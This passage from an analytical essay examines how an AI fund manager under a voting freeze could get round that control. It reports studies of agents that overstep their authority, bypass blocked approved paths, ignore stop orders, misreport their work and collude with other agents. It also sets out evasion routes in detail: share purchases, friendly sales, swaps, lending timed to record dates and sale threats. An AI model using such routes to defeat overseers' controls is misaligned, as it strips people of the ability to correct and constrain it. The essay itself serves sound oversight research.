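Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action a′ in the next state, including those the overseers would override, and the formula does not include P_A. Leaving γ aside, the agent values holding at 10, the reward for a vote that goes through, so it always holds its shares, although this earns only 1 on average. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered.

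Sarsa, a related method, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. When an override is possible, that can mean either the action the policy picked or the action that really happened. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the picked action, so it values holding at 10 and ignores the freeze. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that happened, so it values holding at 1 and the agent lends. Because empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one, the agent learns to avoid situations where it expects an override, but once in such a situation it does nothing to avoid the override.

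Experiments in small artificial environments agreed with the theory. In one, the agent could exploit a flaw in the reward. A supervisor checked in simulation whether the agent would do so, and stopped it from acting for real if it did. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor kept catching them. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt argued that the agents that got caught were preferable because they made the flaw obvious.

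In two other environments, however, the agents that ignored overrides left their own off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later moves random, while the agents that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later formal treatment of the same model, notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how its decisions may be overridden.

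A real freeze might also fail to meet the conditions of the Q-learning proof, which requires the agent to repeatedly see every action carried out in every state. If the manager can tell that voting is frozen, and no vote ever goes through during a freeze, it never observes what such a vote would do, so the proof no longer applies. The theory also assumes that the training record contains the action actually carried out. If the record instead contains the action the agent requested and shows that it had no effect, even a Q-learning agent learns that the freeze is part of how the world works and plans around it.

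### Which kind of learner today's agents resemble

Today's language-model agents are probably more like the learners that account for a block than those that ignore it. This is inferred from how the agents work, and no experiment has settled it. When a tool refuses a request, the agent usually gets an error message. The request and the error stay in the text the agent reads before its next step, so it can treat the block as a fact about the world.

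Common training methods also suggest that an agent would look for another route. Many developers train agents with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if the episodes containing it earned a high reward. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses such training when something overrides part of the agent's behaviour. The agent learns nothing from the overridden steps, while the other steps update its policy as usual. The analysis covers physical control tasks, not language models. If it carries over, a fund manager whose voting power was frozen during parts of its training would learn nothing from the votes it could not cast. But it would still learn from its trades and loans in the same episodes, and would come to favour those that best serve its goal without a vote.

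There are reasons to doubt this, though. Language models can also learn to stop and ask, both from human writing and from people's judgements of their answers. The theory also describes what an agent learns over many overrides, while a manager might meet its first freeze after its training has ended. It would then have only its general habits and the freeze order to guide it.

One of those habits is recovering from errors. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) points out that agents work towards goals rather than following a fixed list of steps, so when a tool fails they may retry, switch to another tool or put together a new sequence. In its example, an agent must scan a file before uploading it, but the scanner is down. The agent might find another scanner, or it might upload the file unscanned. Both complete the task, but the second skips the safeguard. A fund manager that treated a freeze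 as a breakdown could likewise complete its task by bypassing the freeze.

Researchers also disagree about when an agent should persist. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests web agents on barriers such as dead links, paywalls and overloaded services, and treats finding an acceptable substitute source as a skill. It expects the agent to give an honest report or ask the user only when it can't reach such a source. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers tasks in which a necessary tool keeps failing and no alternative exists. It expects the agent to report the failure, and counts presenting a workaround as a complete result as a mistake. An agent that had mostly learned to find substitutes might also look for a way around a freeze, unless the order made clear that someone had closed the route on purpose.

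### Blocking the approved path

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how models respond to a block. It tested ten models on seven workplace tasks in a computer terminal, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent may scale down the team's services or ask for an extension. It also has access to a working tool for transferring credits, but it needs the finance department's approval to take them from another team.

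The researchers ran every combination of model, task and situation three times. With eight situations, this came to 1,680 runs. A program scored each run by inspecting the resulting files and services, so the score did not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. The table shows the results for six of the eight situations, with 210 runs in each.

| Situation | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
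|---|---|
| Approved path open, shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Approved path open, rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Approved path open, shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Approved path open, shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Approved path blocked, shortcut forbidden | 37 |

Blocking the approved path had by far the largest effect on whether the agents took the shortcut, while raising the stakes had no effect. The agents responded to how useful the shortcut was, as the argument about unblocked strategies predicts. They almost never took it when it was permitted but did not help with the task.

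Even so, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, and models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the whole experiment, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In two runs on the credits task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 each did what the rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

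A review carried out largely by other language models confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the approved route first. In 69, it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limit, so ignorance of the rules does not explain most of the shortcuts. A few agents then misreported their work. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, falsely said that finance had approved an unauthorised transfer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still found no sign of coherent planning against the users.

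A freeze would block a fund manager's usual path but leave its alternatives permitted, because trading and lending would still be its job. The experiment didn't test this combination, because the shortcut was forbidden whenever the approved path was blocked. Permission and a blocked path each made shortcuts more common, so together they would probably produce more than 37 in 210 from the same models, though how many more is a guess. The size of the effect also depends on how these tasks worked, since agents could complete them only by getting past the block.

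### A way to report the obstacle

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tested three ways to reduce the shortcuts. They repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced most of the cases, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then tested each change separately. In the first version, they added a general reminder to report obstacles and not break policy. In the second, they stated in the prompt what was off limits in that task. In the third, they provided an approved tool for recording the obstacle, and they counted a report as finishing the task if the agent had tried the approved path first. Each change cut the shortcuts to 4 of 18 runs.

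The counts were equal, but the other runs ended differently. With the reminder or the stated limit, the agent left the task undone in most of them. With the reporting tool, all 14 ended in an accepted report, which a human could act on. The tool gave the agent another way to succeed despite the block. If the same held for a fund, a manager that could fulfill its duty by telling the overseers "I cannot do this while voting is frozen" would have less reason to look for a way around the freeze.

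All three changes reduced shortcuts in both models, but more in Gemini 3.1 Pro (from seven in nine runs to none or one) than in Gemini 3 Flash (from six to three or four). With so few runs, the true rates could be quite different. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode a maintenance lock, finished the job and only then filed a report about the obstacle. Overseers who read only that report might think the agent had stopped at the lock.

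Reminders and reports also rely on the agent's cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this cooperation in older models by ordering them to halt during a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs. In half of those runs, the order arrived as an ordinary message, which the agents acknowledged every time before finishing the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of its runs. Software that ended the agent's session when the order appeared worked in all 120 trials, across six models. Current models may obey more often, but the result shows that an agent can understand an order to stop and still put its task first.

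### Overstepping with the permitted path open

Agents also exceed their instructions when nothing blocks them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of this. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum without the user's authorisation.

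Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, went beyond their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model, its settings and the software that ran it. More reasoning did not change the rate overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Safety training may have taught models to recognise attacks better than limits on their authority.

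The agents could ask a simulated user questions at any time. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they asked something before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between models, settings and types of task. However, the agents chose whether to ask, and a cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. The experiment with the reporting tool is better evidence that a channel to the overseers changes behaviour, because the researchers decided which runs had the tool.

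Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, report much higher figures. The more capable models, those that completed at least 90 per cent of tasks, overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, most often by looking up data that the task did not require. The researchers designed the 648 tasks to tempt agents to overstep. Each task has a permitted route that takes some effort and, in most cases, six tempting routes that are not permitted. They kept a task only if agents took a forbidden route in at least two of eight trial runs. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

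The agents rarely needed to overstep. On 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run finished the job within its limits. Some models with low rates of overstepping were weak. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in 3 per cent of runs but completed only 27 per cent of its tasks. The three models that overstepped most did so consistently. If one of them overstepped on a task at all, it did so in about 85 per cent of its attempts at that task. This consistency would help overseers who wanted to replay a manager with and without a freeze.

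Taken at face value, the figures from these three studies suggest that agents became much less obedient between May and November 2026. But the studies measured different things:

| Study | Permitted path | What counted | Choice of tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Open or blocked | One type of shortcut per task | Written for the experiment | 2% open, 18% blocked |
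| Zhang and colleagues | Open | Actions outside the user's instruction | Based on real cases | 19% |
| Cao and colleagues | Open | Any of several planned temptations | Only tasks that had tempted trial agents | 43–61% for the more capable models |

Failure rates are hard to compare across these studies. An agent has more chances to fail in a task with six temptations than in a task with one, and dropping the tasks that no model failed raises the rate further. The studies also tested mostly different models. *Instrumental Choices* provides the relevant comparison for a freeze because it tested the same models on the same tasks with the path open and with it blocked.

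### Agents with financial targets

Other researchers have tested agents in simulated financial jobs, which are closer to a fund manager's work. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models a portfolio to manage, with a cap on how much of it they could hold in a risky asset. When a user asked outright for a trade above the cap, no model made it. When the models had a return target and nobody suggested breaking the cap, two models broke it in more than 90 per cent of cases and two others in more than 30 per cent.

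A longer version of the test ran for 30 periods, and the agents remembered earlier periods. The return target went up every ten periods but stayed the same in matched control runs. All eight models kept to the cap for the first ten periods, and they never broke it in the control runs. Then the target rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, and the average share of trades that broke the cap jumped from zero to 87.5 per cent. In a similar test the agents set wages, and the final cost target was below the legal minimum wage. Five models eventually paid illegal wages at least some of the time, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did.

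In these tests, the target moved out of reach. A freeze could also put a target out of reach, by removing the means of meeting it. If agents respond the same way in both cases, a manager with years of clean records could change its behaviour within days of a freeze. This is an inference, because Ling and colleagues never took a tool away. Their results do suggest that good behaviour under an easy target is a poor guide to behaviour under an impossible one.

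Newer models still try to place forbidden orders. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models traded in a simulation where a program rejected any order that broke the rules or that the account could not cover. It rejected 8.9 per cent of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 per cent from Claude Fable and 18.9 per cent from Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in more than 40 per cent of its sessions. These rejections record failed attempts rather than workarounds. The models kept no memory of earlier exchanges, so the test could not show what an agent does once it knows that a route is closed.

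*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in another simulated market. On legitimate tasks, the only alerts they triggered were for trading with themselves. Sonnet also refused all 240 requests to design ways of evading surveillance.

Agents can also reach a goal by coordinating with other agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) summarises experiments in which language-model agents ran competing firms in a simulated market and each tried to maximise its own profit. Without being told to cooperate, they held back from competing and divided the market between them, and only strict enforcement curbed this. The experiments were small, often with two agents and fixed rules. But other companies in the fund's economy would probably use AI agents too, and a tacit understanding with them could serve the manager's goal without the manager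 using any of its four powers in an unusual way.

### From minutes to years

Most of these tests were short. Zhang and colleagues gave each run a five-minute deadline, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed half an hour of working time. A fund manager would act for years, and longer work may bring out behaviour that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built for long tasks often kept trying to get past restrictions at which earlier models had stopped, and that the company's existing evaluations had not picked this up.

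Over such a period the manager could prepare for a freeze, which the agents in these tests had no chance to do. In Langlois and Everitt's models, some agents learn to avoid situations where an override is likely. A manager that had been through several freezes on voting might similarly keep a block of shares on loan to sympathetic investors at all times. It would not need to change anything when the next freeze came, and its lending would look normal. Whether a language-model agent would learn this depends on what it remembers and on whether its developers keep training it on records of its own work.

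The benchmarks also count breaches of a rule, but a manager could work around a blocked power using only permitted actions. In the merger described earlier, the manager was allowed to lend shares, so every loan would have passed a test that checked only for forbidden actions. None of the experiments described here measured substitution, which would require taking one power away, leaving the others lawful and recording whether the agent still brings about the result.

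The agents may also have behaved differently than they would have outside a test. *Instrumental Choices* reports a search of the transcripts that found only 11 of 1,680 runs in which the agent clearly remarked that it might be in a test, but an agent could suspect this without writing it down. A manager facing a real freeze on a real fund would have less reason to suspect a test.

More time could also help the overseers. If a manager reports an obstacle, they can respond within days by lifting the freeze, explaining it or changing the manager's target. But in the experiment with the reporting tool, filing a report ended the task. A fund manager would still have its target after filing one, and reporting might lose its effect if the overseers left its reports unanswered for months.

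## Votes frozen: influence through buying, selling and the threat to sell

If the overseers freeze voting but leave trading alone, the manager can't cast the fund's votes, but it can still influence who holds the other votes by buying and selling shares. This is because selling a share normally transfers both its vote and its claim on profits. Executives also still know that their largest owner may sell.

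The merger described earlier fails by 15 million votes to 25 million when the fund's 60 million shares abstain. In this example, each share is worth $40, and abstaining shares count towards the minimum attendance, so the meeting is valid.

### Buying control back

Suppose an investment company owns 12 million of the 25 million shares opposed to the merger. The company itself has 50 million shares, worth $20 each, and the fund already holds 30 per cent of them. The manager buys another 21 per cent for $210 million and uses its new majority to replace the directors. The new directors vote the company's 12 million shares for the merger, which passes by 27 million votes to 13 million.

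This works because an owner needs only just over half of a company's shares to control every vote that the company holds elsewhere. Whether the manager can do it depends on what exactly the overseers froze:

| Votes covered by the freeze | Result after the purchase (millions) | Merger | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's votes in the merging company | 27 for, 13 against | Passes | 40% |
| The fund's own votes in every company | 15 for, 25 against | Fails | 0% |
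| Those, plus the votes of any company the fund controls | 15 for, 13 against | Passes | 20% |

(Leakage here is the swing in the margin divided by the 60 million votes that the freeze removed. A vote that changes sides moves the margin by two.)

Under the middle version, the manager can buy the majority but can't use it to replace the directors. The directors might still listen to an owner that will eventually get its votes back, so zero is the lowest plausible figure.

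The widest freeze perversely lets the manager silence an opponent by buying it. Once the fund controls the investment company, the freeze covers that company's votes too, so its 12 million votes against the merger no longer count. Making the frozen shares copy the other shareholders' votes would not help, because those shareholders now favour the merger by 15 to 13. Overseers who count the fund's holdings together in this way would also have to let the old directors go on voting, or block the purchase.

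The manager could remove opposing votes without buying a company. If it bought just over 10 million shares from opponents before the record date, the merger would pass, with 15 million votes for and slightly fewer against. But it would need to know which shareholders were opponents. Ten million shares bought at random would include about 3.75 million from supporters and 6.25 million from opponents, and the merger would still fail. A public offer to all shareholders might draw a larger proportion from opponents than random buying would, because people who think a company is about to make a mistake are keener to sell.

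Time is the main obstacle. If 100,000 of the investment company's shares change hands each day and the manager buys a tenth of them, it would need more than four years to buy 10.5 million. To buy them faster, it would need a private deal with a large holder or a public offer, and both leave records. Many European countries also require a buyer who passes about 30 per cent of the votes to bid for everyone else's shares. The strongest evidence for an overseer is the investment company's change of position on the merger soon after it got a new owner. The purchase alone is weak evidence, since a fund of this size would buy shares in companies all the time.

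### The firms that carry out the freeze

Someone has to carry out a voting freeze. A custodian, usually a bank, holds the shares and passes on voting instructions. A voting agent collects the instructions and delivers them to the shareholder meeting. The overseers may also appoint a trustee to vote the frozen shares.

A manager that bought shares in these firms could gain influence over the people who decide which shares the freeze covers and how strictly to apply it. If the overseers had frozen its votes in only one company, it could still help elect the custodian's directors. No investor is known to have tried this, and it would face obstacles from client contracts, the trustee's legal duties, and bank supervisors, who in many countries must approve large stakes.

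The bigger problem, though, is that the imagined fund might not need to buy anything. A fund that owned most productive capital would probably own much of the country's banks and voting agents before any freeze, so overseers who searched for recent purchases would find nothing. They would have to choose firms in advance that the fund does not own, perhaps abroad.

### Vivendi's stake in Mediaset

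Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, took away most of an investor's votes but let it keep the economic benefit of its shares. In 2016 the French media group Vivendi bought 28.8 per cent of the Italian broadcaster Mediaset, against the wishes of Mediaset's controlling shareholder, Fininvest, the Berlusconi family's holding company. Vivendi also held 23.9 per cent of Telecom Italia, according to Apa and Bassini. Italian law barred a company with more than 40 per cent of electronic communications revenue from earning more than 10 per cent of revenue in the wider media sector. AGCOM (2017) found Vivendi in breach and gave it 12 months to comply.

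AGCOM's *Delibera 338/18/CONS* (2018) records the solution. Vivendi kept just under 10 per cent of the votes and transferred the other shares, 19.19 per cent of the company, to an independent trustee, Simon Fiduciaria. Vivendi could still receive dividends. The trustee could vote only to protect the stake's value and ease of sale, and never for candidates put forward by Vivendi, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Consob gela Vivendi* reported.

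AGCOM also considered other routes to influence. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Vivendi could not exert significant influence over Mediaset by any means or sell the stake to Telecom Italia or its affiliates. But Vivendi kept the right to instruct the trustee on decisions that allow dissenting shareholders to withdraw from the company, according to MFE-MediaForEurope's *Share capital structure* (2025). Under Italian law, these include some of the most important decisions, such as moving a company abroad.

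In 2019 Mediaset proposed to merge its Italian and Spanish businesses under a Dutch holding company, and its board refused to let the trustee vote. Vivendi's *In refusing Simon Fiduciaria the right to vote* (2019) called the exclusion unlawful and argued that the merger would wipe out minority shareholders' rights without paying them a premium. Vivendi also said the merger would have failed if the trustee had voted. Digital TV Europe's *Vivendi piles pressure on Mediaset over MediaForEurope vote* (2019) reported that Mediaset accused Vivendi of making false statements to depress the share price. Mediaset also argued that Vivendi had bought its Mediaset shares in breach of their 2016 agreement, and Mediaset's chairman said Vivendi wanted to stop a competitor from growing.

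Figures from a second meeting, in January 2020, support Vivendi's claim about the effect of the exclusion. Supporters cast 79.8 per cent of the votes, representing 48.2 per cent of all shares, according to Digital TV Europe's *Vivendi and Mediaset trade accusations in wake of controversial EGM* (2020). About 12 per cent of the shares were present but not in favour. If the trustee's 19.19 per cent had joined them, support would have fallen to about 61 per cent, below the two thirds that Italian law requires, so excluding the trustee's votes made Fininvest's votes decisive.

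Vivendi still derailed the merger by going to court. The freeze had left it the right to sue, which any shareholder has. That right is not among the imagined manager's four powers, but an AI manager that could instruct lawyers would have it as a fifth, which would be easy to forget.

In September 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Vivendi SA v Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni* (2020) that the Italian law breached the freedom to set up business in other member states. The court accepted that protecting media pluralism could justify a restriction, but found that the law's revenue thresholds bore no relation to the risk because they did not show whether a company could influence what the media published. The law also left out mobile and internet services, and it treated a company in which an investor merely had influence as if the investor controlled it. The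 ruling concerned market freedoms, not the design of freezes, but a freeze can have the same fault the court found in AGCOM's rule, which measured something other than the influence it was meant to limit.

In 2021, Vivendi, Fininvest and Mediaset announced a settlement. Vivendi would vote to move Mediaset's headquarters to the Netherlands and sell Fininvest 5 per cent of the company at €2.70 a share. The trustee's stake would be sold on the market over five years at rising minimum prices, and Fininvest could buy whatever was left unsold each year. Vivendi also promised not to buy more shares for five years, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Vivendi Negotiates Settlement Agreement With Fininvest and Mediaset* explains. The 5 per cent block cost about €160 million and gave Fininvest 49.2 per cent of the shares and a majority of the votes, according to *Mediaset's top investor ups stake in peace deal with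 Vivendi*. In October 2025, the trustee still held about 19 per cent of one of the company's two classes of shares.

### Selling to a buyer whose vote is predictable

The sale to Fininvest decided who controlled Mediaset, and it was clear how the buyer would vote. The imagined manager could use the same kind of sale to influence a single decision. If it sold 10.5 million of the fund's shares to an investor who favours the merger, those shares could be voted again and the merger would pass by 25.5 million votes to 25 million. Selling the $420 million block at a 5 per cent discount would cost the fund $21 million.

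The AI can sell the fund's shares to a buyer likely to vote the way it wants, without any agreement about the vote. Many investors publish their past votes, and some have obvious interests, such as shares in the other company in a merger. The sale won't have the intended effect if the buyer changes its mind or receives the shares after the record date. It also won't work if the overseers require the buyer to accept the freeze along with the shares, though that condition would lower the price.

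When the fund sells shares, it normally gives up its share of the company's later profits, which is a loss if the manager expects the merger to raise them. Lending the shares avoids that loss, and so does a derivative called a total return swap. In a swap, a bank pays an investor whatever a shareholder would have gained from dividends and price rises, while the investor pays the bank interest and covers any fall in the price. The bank usually buys the same number of shares to protect itself against changes in the price. If the manager sold its 10.5 million shares to a bank and took out a swap on them, the fund would gain or lose almost exactly as before, but the bank would hold the votes.

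The manager's reasons for choosing that buyer would be the clearest record of such a sale. A manager that wants the best price asks several buyers for offers. If the manager approached only one, accepted less than others would have paid and sold just before a record date, the overseers would have good reason to ask why. A swap on the same shares soon afterwards would show that the fund had not wanted to reduce its stake.

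### How TCI placed its swaps on CSX

In *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York examined in detail how an investor had chosen its swap banks. The investor, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), was a London hedge fund that wanted to change how the American railway company CSX was run. American law required anyone who owned more than 5 per cent of a listed company to disclose it publicly within ten days. TCI used swaps, which it argued did not count as ownership.

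TCI made its first swaps in October 2006, and by the end of March 2007 they covered about 14 per cent of CSX. It spread them over eight banks so that none would have to buy more than 5 per cent of CSX and disclose its holding. The banks bought almost one CSX share for each share covered by the swaps. Four of them matched every swap, and Merrill Lynch matched 15 of its 16. TCI meanwhile told CSX that it could convert its swaps into shares whenever it liked, and that there were "no limits" to what it would do if the company refused its demands.

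When a contest for board seats became likely, TCI moved swaps on 28.4 million shares to Deutsche Bank and on 18 million to Citigroup between October and November 2007. It left swaps on only 1,000 shares with each of the other six banks, to obscure which two mattered. TCI's head, Christopher Hohn, said he made the move partly because of the credit crisis, as he thought commercial banks were safer. He also admitted discussing whether these two banks would be helpful if their shares were voted. A hedge fund inside Deutsche Bank had its own stake in CSX and had shared information with TCI.

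Banks differed in how they treated such shares. Deutsche Bank did not forbid swap clients to influence its votes. Citigroup usually did not vote the shares, but said it might. Credit Suisse seems to have had a policy of not voting them in a contest if the client asked for its vote. TCI could therefore have stopped Credit Suisse from voting against it by asking for its support. The imagined manager could also use a policy like this to take opponents' shares out of the count.

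CSX accused TCI of hiding its ownership and of failing to disclose that it was acting with another hedge fund, 3G Capital. It asked the court to bar both funds from voting their shares. TCI replied that its swap contracts gave it no right to the banks' shares or votes, and did not require the banks to buy shares. SEC staff largely supported this reading of the law, without commenting on the facts. They said that a client does not become an owner because a bank buys or votes shares for its own economic reasons, but they could not rule out that a swap might amount to evasion in unusual circumstances. Trade associations for the swaps industry warned that a broad ruling would disrupt the market.

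Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled against TCI on disclosure. He found that it had used the swaps as part of a plan to avoid reporting its stake, and treated it as the owner of the banks' shares for disclosure purposes. As evidence of an agreement on votes, CSX pointed to shares that had moved into Deutsche Bank just before the record date and out again afterwards. Kaplan called the question of whether TCI had an agreement with the bank a close one and left it open. He was not persuaded that TCI had an understanding with any of the other banks. The case is therefore good evidence that an investor chose banks with their votes in mind, but much weaker evidence that it gained any votes by doing so.

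Kaplan prohibited further disclosure violations but concluded that precedent did not allow him to stop the funds from voting. Their campaign for seats on CSX's board succeeded, according to McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011). In *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that it could not bar the funds from voting because shareholders had had enough time to consider the late disclosures. The judges disagreed about when swaps count as ownership and left the matter undecided. They also sent the case back for further findings on whether the two funds had acted as a group.

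TCI was avoiding a duty to disclose rather than a freeze, and it could always vote the shares it owned outright. But the case shows how hard enforcement can be. The court had access to TCI's emails and testimony under oath, yet it took three months from CSX's complaint to establish what TCI had done, and the votes still counted.

### The threat to sell

An owner can also influence a company without affecting any votes, if its executives care about the share price. Admati and Pfleiderer model this in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (2009). In their model, an executive can benefit himself at shareholders' expense, and only a large shareholder can see it. If that shareholder sells, other investors suspect bad news and the price drops.

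Suppose a chief executive wants to make an acquisition worth $3 million to him in prestige that would cost the shareholders $100 million. His pay includes 2 per cent of the company's value today and 2 per cent of its value in the long run. If nobody knows the acquisition is bad, today's price doesn't react. He loses only $2 million, from the long-run part of his pay, and goes ahead. If a shareholder who knows it is bad sells and today's value falls by $60 million, the chief executive loses another $1.2 million. His total loss is then $3.2 million, which is more than the acquisition is worth to him, so he doesn't make it. Any fall above $50 million would stop him.

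The threat is believable because shareholders may also sell for innocent reasons, such as a need for cash. Other investors are therefore unsure what a sale means, and the price falls by $60 million, not the full $100 million. A shareholder with 10 per cent saves up to $4 million by selling before the rest of the bad news comes out. If every sale revealed the whole truth, the price would fall at once to what the shares were worth, and selling would save nothing. Admati and Pfleiderer found that the threat often brings executives closer to what shareholders want. But it can work quite differently when the problem is a worthwhile step that executives would rather avoid.

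Edmans's *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia* (2009) argues that a large shareholder's ability to sell can make executives less short-sighted. Investment in research or training lowers this year's profit, and investors who see only the profit may mistake a company that is investing for one that is failing. A large shareholder has reason to find out which is true, because it can sell if the news is bad. If it keeps its shares despite poor profits, the price holds up better, so executives have less to fear from investing. A larger stake gives the shareholder more reason to investigate, but only up to a point, because it also leaves fewer shares for others to trade and makes selling harder. A moderate stake therefore works best for this purpose.

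Neither model gives the large shareholder a vote, so in theory a freeze on voting would leave this kind of influence intact. *Behind the Scenes* (McCahery, Sautner and Starks, 2016) surveyed 143 institutional investors. Over the previous five years, 49 per cent had sold shares because they were unhappy with a company's performance and 39 per cent because they were unhappy with its governance. But 63 per cent had held direct discussions with management, and 45 per cent had spoken privately with the board. Investors usually tried to intervene before selling, and they regarded the two as complementary. Executives may therefore take a threat to sell less seriously when it comes from an owner that cannot vote. The survey relies on the investors' own accounts, and it can't show how often companies gave in.

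### Would anyone believe a majority owner?

These investors could sell without moving the market much, but the imagined fund owns 60 per cent of the company. Suppose the manager sells 5 million shares quickly, instead of spreading the sale over a year, and the price drops from $40 to $32. It receives $160 million instead of the $200 million it might have had, and the fund's remaining 55 million shares are worth $440 million less for as long as the price stays down. A chief executive with 100,000 shares loses $800,000. Considered on its own, carrying out the threat would cost the fund $480 million, so the executive might well decide that the manager was bluffing.

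But a fund that owns most of the economy deals with many companies, and each can watch what happens to the others. If it owns a thousand, the $480 million comes to less than half a million dollars for each of the rest. Punishing one company would be worthwhile if the others then did slightly more of what the manager wanted. A fixed decision rule could make the threat even more believable. A human seller may give up as losses mount, but executives who had seen an AI manager follow the same rule several times would have less reason to expect it to give up. These are inferences from the model, and no experiment has tested them.

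The manager could not carry out its threat to sell in every company at once, because the other owners would have to buy the shares. If the fund owned 60 per cent of all shares and wanted to sell a tenth of its holdings, the other owners would have to increase theirs by 15 per cent. To buy everything, they would have to hold two and a half times as much as now. The threat is therefore most believable when it concerns one company or a few.

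Refusing to buy new shares costs the fund less than selling existing ones, because it doesn't have to accept a low price. Suppose a company needs $500 million of new capital, and the fund would normally provide $300 million to match its 60 per cent stake. If the manager refuses, the other owners have to put in $500 million instead of the $200 million they expected, or the company has to cut its plans. The fund ends up with a smaller share of the votes, but that hardly matters while its votes are frozen. Managers ordinarily have many good reasons not to buy, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the manager is trying to influence the company.

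A threat that works may leave no trades to find, because the executive gives way and the sale never happens. The manager might not need to state the threat if executives already knew how it had treated other companies. An overseer would be more likely to find evidence in records of meetings and messages with executives, or in small sales shortly before a board made an important decision. A company that changed its plans soon after such contact would also deserve a closer look, although it might simply have heard a good argument. Overseers could forbid these conversations during a freeze, much as AGCOM barred Vivendi from using influence of any kind, but that would cut companies off from the owner of most of their shares.

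## Votes frozen: deciding who votes by lending and recalling shares

Lending shares can transfer the same votes as selling them to a friendly buyer, but the fund keeps the gain or loss on the shares and earns a fee. A voting freeze also makes lending more powerful than usual, because the borrower can vote shares that would otherwise go unvoted.

### How a loan moves a vote

Large owners usually lend through an agent, often the custodian bank that holds their shares. In a typical American loan, the agent takes collateral worth 102 per cent of the shares' value, according to *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* (Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess, 2015). The borrower receives legal title to the shares and can normally vote as it chooses, according to *Shareholder rights to requisition a general meeting and to propose resolutions*, a guide by the law firm CMS. If the borrower sells the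 shares before the record date, the buyer gets the votes.

The manager could lend shares just before the record date, recall them just after it and hold all of them again weeks before the meeting. Aggarwal and colleagues looked at 7,415 record dates at American companies and found that the meeting took place 53 days later on average. An overseer who checked the loans on the day of the meeting would find nothing unusual.

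Lending is also cheaper than selling. In the merger described earlier, selling 10.5 million shares to a supporter at a discount cost the fund $21 million. The average borrowing fee in the data that Aggarwal and colleagues used was 0.483 per cent a year. At that rate, lending the same shares, worth $420 million, for two weeks would earn the fund about $78,000. The supporter would have to put up roughly $428 million of collateral, but would get it back.

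### A merger decided by 100 shares

Suppose a smaller company has 1,000 shares, and the fund holds 400, which go unvoted during the freeze. The other holders plan to cast 270 votes for a merger and 330 against, so it would fail by 60 votes. The manager favours the merger and lends 100 shares to supporters, who hold them on the record date. The merger now passes by 370 votes to 330. If the manager recalls the shares before the record date, the supporters lose those 100 votes and the merger fails.

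If supporters end up with every lent share, the manager needs to lend only 61, one more than the 60-vote gap. Leakage would then be 15 per cent of the 400 frozen votes, compared with 25 per cent when the manager lends 100.

That is a strong assumption, because many borrowers are short sellers, who sell the shares to whoever wants to buy. Suppose the manager lends x shares, of which s end up with supporters and the rest with opponents. The merger passes if

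270 + s > 330 + (x − s)

which is the same as

s > (x + 60)/2

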